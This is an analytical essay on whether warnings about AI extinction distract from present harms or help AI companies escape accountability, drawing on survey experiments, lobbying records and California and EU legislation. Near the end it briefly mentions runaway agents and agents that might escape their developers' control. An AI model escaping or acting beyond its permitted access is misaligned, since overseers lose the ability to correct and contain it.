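The answer also depends on whether one measures the share of coverage given to present harms or the amount. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a year, 40 of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then make its editors more interested in AI, and the next year they publish 150 articles, 50 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent, but readers get ten more articles on present harms. Anyone who looked only at the percentages would wrongly conclude that talk of extinction had reduced coverage of present harms.

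### The critics of 2023

Critics said the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction drew attention away from present harms. Mark Riedl, an American computer scientist, objected that focusing on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter, and added that research funding and attention are limited. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, undermining reliable information and using up natural resources. He wanted people to spend their time on privacy, bias and the effects on society and the environment because these "are actually happening".

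Joanna Bryson, who teaches in Berlin, called existential risk a fantasy that distracts from real issues. She also suspected that the statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. That accusation concerns motives, so it needs different evidence from the claim that talk of existential risk is a distraction.

Riedl's version is closest to the four-step argument. Calo mainly disagreed about what threatens humanity, and he could be right about that even if the statement hadn't diverted any attention.

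The editors of *Nature*, a British journal, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also made this complaint. Meta had commercial reasons to prefer discussing current products to discussing restrictions on future models, so the complaint is not limited to critics of the industry or to one region.

### Four supposed effects

Most of these remarks appeared in interviews, blogs and social media posts, and few of the critics explained how the distraction works. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. According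 to this argument, these effects distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. They attributed the executives' prominence to the power and money those executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down.

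Researchers found little evidence that companies consistently talk about future risks to avoid discussing present harms. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive said that biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model were unacceptable, and Google took the feature that produced them offline.

In 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. He has since signed SB 53, so the veto is no longer good evidence that politicians resist laws on such risks. California has both SB 53 and rules on automated hiring, and did not have to give up one to get the other.

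Swoboda and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but they concede that it could cause some distraction. Someone worried about bias might want to remove prejudiced and abusive material from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this ineffective. A company with only one team available for the work would have to choose which concern to address.

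Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute gives him a stake in the answer. A bigger problem is that the reconstruction requires critics to prove more than they need to. Riedl's argument depends on a limited budget and a large new demand on it, but not on hype or self-interested executives. He could accept everything Swoboda and colleagues wrote about investment and still keep his objection. Evidence that present harms still receive attention does not refute him either, because he could say they would have received more without the talk of extinction.

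Worrying about extinction could make people worry less about AI's present harms, or it could make them worry more. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes the second view. This is plausible, since a person who starts to distrust AI companies over one danger may listen more readily to warnings about another. Experiments can test at least this part of the dispute.

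### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They found participants through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

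In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does.

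| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
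| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually count a result as significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, they could expect three or four to pass the threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

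The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or showed no clear change. The exception was in the May experiment, where ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. A fall would be expected if talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, but this one narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

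The June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its result is more reliable than the earlier one because the experiment was larger and each participant rated every statement, instead of one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But all the June participants were American, so the experiment could not show whether the fall would recur among Britons.

The June figures for impact show no significant effect, but they imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop in Americans' concern is therefore unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

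The participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In June they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They expected both to have about equally serious effects.

Someone using a rating scale can give both discrimination and extinction eight out of ten, but a minister with parliamentary time for one AI bill has to decide what goes in it. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the first two experiments, but they tested the attention claim using the ratings. Their results describe what individuals thought immediately after reading five headlines. Months of alarming news might affect people differently, and parliamentary agendas and research budgets are not averages of individual worries. The experiments included nobody from continental Europe, so they cannot show whether French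 or German readers would react as Americans did.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes puts the finding more cautiously than her paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

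### What moves people to act

Two later studies examined which dangers of AI might move people to act, rather than just worry them, and extinction came last in both.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025), with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The average respondent saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from giving every message the top rating.

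Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

These scores are relative. Respondents had to reject one message in every question, so a low-scoring message might still have persuaded some of them. The results are also less encouraging for critics of discrimination than they first appear, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test discrimination as a theme. They suggest that stories about AI bias can seem as remote from daily life as extinction.

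They believe that AI could cause extinction and want public pressure to reduce the risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this message to fail. They offer three psychological explanations for the failure: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test cannot show which of these matters most.

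Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which got many Americans to think about nuclear war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people alive then remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive once people have something comparable to picture.

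The other study is a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the director describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who campaign. He planned to measure actions, such as signing a petition, as well as what people said they would do.

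In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The news seems to have influenced what participants wrote. More of them expressed anger about child safety in their own words during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok peaked. A similar trial in another month might therefore rank the harms differently.

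The two studies' results differ on jobs, which was the top theme in America but scored much lower in Britain. The American study did not include an environmental theme. Both studies predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. Neither tested messages in continental Europe.

If the risk of extinction motivates so few people, it can hardly have drawn large numbers away from campaigning against present harms. Search data suggest the same. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

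Some campaigners no longer treat extinction risk and present harms as rival causes. In February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms, held a small joint march of about 300 people through London. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's organisers say that both groups turned out in equal numbers and call the march a success for cooperation between interests that had long opposed each other. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres across Britain that weekend, also supported the march's organisers.

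### Why politicians may listen when voters do not

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public gives an issue low priority. A message that fails with most voters can therefore still take up much of a government's time. Campaigners need to persuade only one prime minister to get a summit called, while a large street protest takes thousands of people.

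Politicians also hear the warning in person from executives and prize-winning scientists, as Sunak did from his visitors in May 2023, while most voters see it in a headline. National security officials routinely prepare for unlikely disasters and can put a danger on the agenda without having experienced it themselves.

ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, lobbied parliamentarians directly. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on a forum for effective altruists, the group began in December 2024 with no contacts and about three policy advisers. Within sixteen months, 125 politicians from several parties had signed a statement recognising the risk of extinction and calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The group also spearheaded two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to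 a government bill. The assessment recommends giving ControlAI more money, and many of the forum's readers share the group's concerns. Signing is easy for a politician, and the total does not show whether any signatory neglected discrimination or fraud as a result.

A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee named cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as such issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

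The Bletchley summit best supports the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Only one of its four round tables on risks dealt with effects on society such as discrimination. A two-day meeting has a fixed number of sessions, so time spent on one subject is not available for another.

The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could address better. Swoboda and colleagues defend this position by comparing it to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming before local air pollution. The defence works only if somebody deals with bias and misinformation elsewhere.

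Later decisions are harder to attribute to talk of extinction. When Peter Kyle took bias out of the British AI institute's work, he also dismissed "doomsayers". Critics can fairly object that the EU's Code of Practice is less strict about discrimination than about loss of control, but the experts might not have made tests for discrimination compulsory even if nobody had mentioned loss of control. The American state reports on AI left out the idea of machines pursuing their own goals, which suggests that the warnings did not dominate every official agenda.

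A proper test would compare parliamentary questions, committee hours and clauses in bills before and after the spring of 2023. It would also have to separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made politicians more interested in every aspect of AI. No study appears to have done this for either Europe or the United States.

### News, experts and money

Researchers have counted how often newspapers mention different AI risks, but no study appears to establish whether articles about extinction replaced articles about present harms or added to them. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends that show steady or growing interest in AI ethics after 2023. These trends suggest that attention did not collapse, but interest might have grown faster without the warnings about extinction.

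Among experts, at least, concern about extinction has not crowded out concern about other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from several countries, who each chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, each area would have received votes from 12.5 per cent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities received 21.6 per cent. A question about the next five years may have discouraged votes for more distant dangers, so the result is weak evidence of how these specialists would rank extinction over a century.

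Funding is easier to trace than attention, and some grants to critics of present harms grew after the warnings about extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, an American charity, gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. These grants make it implausible that the two groups, both well known, suddenly lost funding. They do not show how smaller organisations fared, and Ford may have begun planning them before the extinction statement appeared.

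Silva found that safety papers made up a growing share of the papers at conferences. That growth could have reduced the share of papers on fairness, or of technical papers on neither subject. No published study seems to have traced research budgets closely enough to tell whether money moved from one field to the other.

Money spent on extinction risk might not otherwise have gone to AI's present harms. A philanthropist persuaded by Bostrom's calculation might otherwise have paid for research on pandemics, and might never have considered a campaign against biased hiring software. Governments are more likely to choose directly between the two, but if Sunak's government had not paid for tests of frontier models, it might have spent the money on something other than AI.

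## Does safety talk help companies avoid accountability?

The accountability claim is that talk of future catastrophe helps companies escape liability or binding rules for what they do now. The experiments on public worry cannot test this claim, because legislators can keep discrimination and fraud on their agenda and still treat the companies responsible leniently. A company that wants a weaker law has to persuade only a few dozen officials and legislators. However, there is evidence of lobbying in the papers companies send to governments, the codes they sign or refuse, and the election campaigns they fund.

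### Four versions of the claim

Critics who make this claim have at least four different benefits to companies in mind.

| What companies supposedly gain | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Legislators debate future harms instead of documented ones | Companies raise distant dangers when officials propose rules on present harms, and officials then drop or weaken those rules |
| Rules that burden rivals | Companies cite catastrophe in support of a rule, its costs fall mainly on smaller or foreign competitors, and it passes |
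| Voluntary commitments in place of binding law | Companies cite catastrophe and offer promises as an alternative to a law, and legislators accept |
| Blame for the machine and not its maker | Courts or regulators excuse a company because its system acted unpredictably |

It is usually easier to find out what a company asked for than whether its argument persuaded officials. Two of the supposed benefits are also hard to combine, because burdening rivals requires a binding law, while replacing law with promises requires legislators to hold back. A company could pursue both aims in different places, but a critic should say which one a given warning serves. Wang wrote in 2024 that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a fuller debate about safety, but he did not trace any specific rule to such language.

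### The tobacco comparison

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), makes the most detailed argument that companies use distant dangers to change the subject. He begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives discussed the danger that new research would lead to restrictions on smoking. They called for more research instead of attacking the new research directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril says that experts for Meta and YouTube still used this tactic in March 2026, when the companies were in court over allegedly addictive products.

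He argues that AI executives are the first to warn that their own products could wipe out civilisation, a tactic that even the nuclear industry never tried. In his view, these warnings made present risks look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control what they had built.

Unlike cigarette companies, which played down the danger of their products, AI executives advertise the danger of theirs, but Kayser-Bril thinks both wanted to hold off rules on products already on sale. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that a company would deliberately advertise danger for this purpose, since politicians who are frightened of AI are likely to regulate it more.

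Kayser-Bril's sequence of events is partly right. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and he founded xAI the same year. In September 2023 von der Leyen read out the statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. But she wanted companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily only until the Act applied.

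Other parts are wrong or incomplete. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March letter, which asked laboratories like theirs to stop. Kayser-Bril also writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but they only signed it; the Center for AI Safety published it. He says that American government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. A White House report from October 2016 did mention that superintelligent machines might cause human extinction, but advised that such concerns should have little influence on current policy.

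The last step in the sequence matters most, because the argument fails unless rules on present harms became weaker. Kayser-Bril says that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after her speech. But three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the makers of the most capable models. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for practical reasons such as late technical standards.

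Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motive. He says they might have agreed on the strategy in secret, but thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked. As a precedent, he cites Musk's promotion of the "hyperloop", a transport system that existed only in theory, which he says Musk used in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California. This is a poor example of the strategy succeeding, because the state began building the railway in 2015.

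Historians of tobacco have better evidence, because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In a 1969 memo, an executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Nobody has published a similar document from an AI company about extinction, though future lawsuits might reveal one.

The cigarette warning label may be a closer parallel. In 1965 Congress made manufacturers print a health warning on every packet, and the same law stopped states from requiring their own warnings. Companies later argued in court that smokers had known the danger. AI companies could benefit similarly if Congress passed a mild law on catastrophic risk that also overrode stricter state laws on discrimination. But so far Trump and his allies have justified overriding state laws mainly by citing competition with China and the cost of complying with many different laws.

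### Accusations from Washington, Paris and Darmstadt

The best-known American accusation came from the political right. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests, for instance by shutting out rivals. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

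Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a technology investor, defended the company and that Amodei stressed how much he agreed with Vice President Vance.

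Sacks and Kayser-Bril both think that companies exaggerate danger for profit, but Sacks believes the resulting fear has produced too many rules, while Kayser-Bril believes it has produced too few. Both could be right, since Sacks was writing about American states and Kayser-Bril mostly about Brussels. But they cannot both be cited to support one general account of the effects of extinction talk.

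In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and for government help with the antitrust problems of coordinating it. Sacks, who had left his post, responded by repeating the charge. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as a suitable inspector, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

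The columnist adds that Amodei asked for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability, and explains that audits and liability affect large and small companies differently. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. At $5 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, but half at one that earns $10 million. The cost of liability depends on how much harm a product does, so a company with a widely used product risks paying more. A large company that wanted to burden small rivals would therefore prefer audits, but it might also prefer them because they can find faults before anyone gets hurt.

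Europeans made the same accusation that month. Kristian Kersting, who teaches machine learning in Darmstadt, called the American proposals regulatory capture, according to stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*. He objected to a handful of companies deciding what is dangerous while asking for an exemption from antitrust law. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the demands came from the top of the class, who wanted everyone behind them to slow down so they could stay ahead. Daniel Abbou of the German AI association suspected the companies were short of computing power and could not keep up their own pace.

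Trump called the warnings a hoax that helped China, while a Chinese state newspaper called them an attempt to hold China back. These critics widely agree that the companies have selfish motives, but their agreement proves little because most of them also had something to lose from a slowdown.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The accusation that safety rules would burden rivals is most plausible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Customers can use them without paying the original developer, and many of the best come from China. A Mozilla report put them just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

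In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that nearly 200 start-ups warned a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. Two days after the start-ups' letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led a second letter against "premature restrictions". Within two weeks more than 270 companies had signed it, including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

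Amodei answered that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. According to *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article on the dispute, he proposed three measures:

- tighter export controls on advanced chips;
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers;
- compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

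The newsletter points out that the first two would protect Anthropic's investment in its own models. The third would bind Anthropic too, but it could weigh more heavily on developers of open models. A developer can correct a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so an open model would have to meet a higher standard before release. The difference in risk is real, but the higher standard would also give a commercial advantage to companies that sell closed models.

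The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that Anthropic's real aim is to control the technology. Its best evidence is from that summer, when AI researchers discovered that Anthropic was secretly limiting what they could do with its Fable 5 model. In response, the company disclosed the limits but kept them. Security researchers then had to run their tests on open models, the kind Anthropic wanted tested more strictly.

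*Will superintelligence kill us?* (EUalive, September 2026), by the European editor Georgi Gotev, takes a more balanced view. It explains that warnings help the leading companies by making a rival's next release politically harder, supporting limits on chip exports, and making paid access look like a public service. Gotev writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Washington to use sanctions and to forbid American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, since a company can oppose a general ban on open models and still want one on Chinese models. But Gotev adds that none of this makes the fear fake, because people may release a product they consider dangerous if they expect a competitor to release it first.

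The companies' behaviour fits the accusation fairly well, but the accusation is true only if officials also adopt such a rule because of the safety argument. American officials have other reasons to restrict Chinese models. On 8 September, security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting know-how from American models on an industrial scale.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a bargain that would separate safety from commercial advantage. Laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, but only if they regularly released capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. A laboratory that cared mainly about safety might accept, but it could also refuse because it considers such releases dangerous.

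### OpenAI and Mistral in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act is the best-documented case of a company publicly calling for rules while privately seeking exemptions. In May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told European officials.

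In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI said that GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system "by itself". The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and the right to update a system for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

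OpenAI got much of what it had asked for in the version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version dropped the amendment and gave makers of large models fewer duties than high-risk status would have. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI might have got them without asking.

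Altman told reporters in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but soon took this back. Together, his positions suggest that he preferred strict rules for the most powerful systems and light ones for what OpenAI was already selling, as critics of extinction talk would expect. But OpenAI based its case for the light rules on its existing safeguards, not on the risk of catastrophe, in a paper that came eight months before the statement on extinction. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for Perrigo, complained that OpenAI had used arguments about AI's usefulness to hide its financial interest. This was ordinary lobbying, which OpenAI would probably have done even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

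Mistral went further than OpenAI and argued against any binding rules for models. In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the AI Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and owned shares in it. The same month, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

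Mistral's influence on the paper is hard to establish, because Aleph Alpha, a German developer, was lobbying too, and Macron had his own worries about European industry. In December negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models against the three governments' wishes, though they exempted many open models from some of the paperwork. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed legislators who had listened to Mistral's case for European independence.

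The joint paper came closer than any of the other cases to replacing law with voluntary commitments. Yet Mistral and the governments based their arguments on competitiveness, and Mensch is one of the industry's best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google had signed with reservations about the effect of the EU's rules on innovation. Meta refused to sign. It complained that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

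Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which concern how companies document their models and whether they respect the rights of writers and artists. A company that hoped to escape scrutiny of its present conduct by talking about catastrophe might make the same choice. But xAI gained little legal freedom, because the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties still apply to it.

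The other signatories do not fit this pattern, since the laboratories whose leaders warn most about extinction accepted all three chapters. Meta, where several senior figures had dismissed such warnings, accepted none. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a signature is weak evidence of concern about safety. The Code is also a way of complying with a law that binds everyone, so signing it does not replace law with promises.

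### California's two bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that companies warned of catastrophe to obtain laws about it. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and the state could have sued those that failed to. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, OpenAI said SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules instead.

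Anthropic first asked legislators to change the bill, in particular so that the state could not punish companies for poor precautions before a catastrophe had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, which would have applied to his company as well as its larger rivals.

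Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. This last objection reverses the accountability claim, because Newsom used the neglect of other dangers to help justify rejecting binding rules on catastrophic risks, which most of the large companies opposed.

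Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it that month. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the EU's Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. A critic could say that Anthropic supported SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, because it feared something stricter. But the law is binding, and a company can now be fined for breaking its published safety promises.

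The law also gives little support to Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Its most demanding requirements apply only to developers with very large revenues, which include Anthropic and its large competitors but not most start-ups.

### Money in American elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It favours a single, light set of national rules over separate state laws. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

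Meta founded its own groups and promised tens of millions of dollars for state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic instead gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Sacks's supporters can read this donation as an attempt to buy rules that suit Anthropic.

Based on the sums announced by then, Leading the Future alone had more than five times what Anthropic gave. Its donors mostly argued that state laws would slow innovation and help China. They evidently thought these arguments were more useful than warnings of extinction for opposing regulation, and they spent part of the money opposing a legislator whose law dealt with catastrophic risk.

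### Blaming the machine

Companies might also avoid blame by describing AI as something with a will of its own. In the essay that angered Sacks, Clark wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", which a reader could take as an excuse made in advance. But 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* also quotes Clark's next thought, that the creature "is of our own creation", and reports that he wanted companies to be open about what they were building.

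Mensch rejects this way of talking. In October 2026 he told the French radio station France Inter that AI is still software that operators can disconnect. He blamed the recent incidents with runaway agents on poor design and supervision, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026). His explanation makes the developers responsible, and in these cases they were Mistral's competitors. It is also compatible with Clark's description, because it may be negligent to give tools and network access to a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

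Warnings could even make it harder for companies to defend themselves. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company that has publicly warned that its agents might escape will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape.

Companies have had little success so far in blaming their AI systems for harm. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

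When parents sued OpenAI over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, the company placed the blame on the user instead, telling the court in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT. Critics of corporate excuses should watch for this argument at least as closely as for descriptions of AI as a mysterious creature.

### Sincere warnings that are also useful

Researchers who do not work for AI companies share the fear, so commercial interest cannot fully explain it. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. All three supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. According to EUalive, more than a thousand employees of large AI labs asked the American government in July 2026 for tools to slow the most advanced AI development.

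Some companies have also been accused of hiding risks, which they would have little reason to do if they were using danger as advertising. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks.

The Townhall columnist notes that two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute seven years before Anthropic was founded, so he probably invested in the company because he was worried about AI. He still stands to gain if the rules these groups want favour Anthropic. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, sees both sincere concern and commercial interest. He told Tom's Hardware that many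 of these views are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

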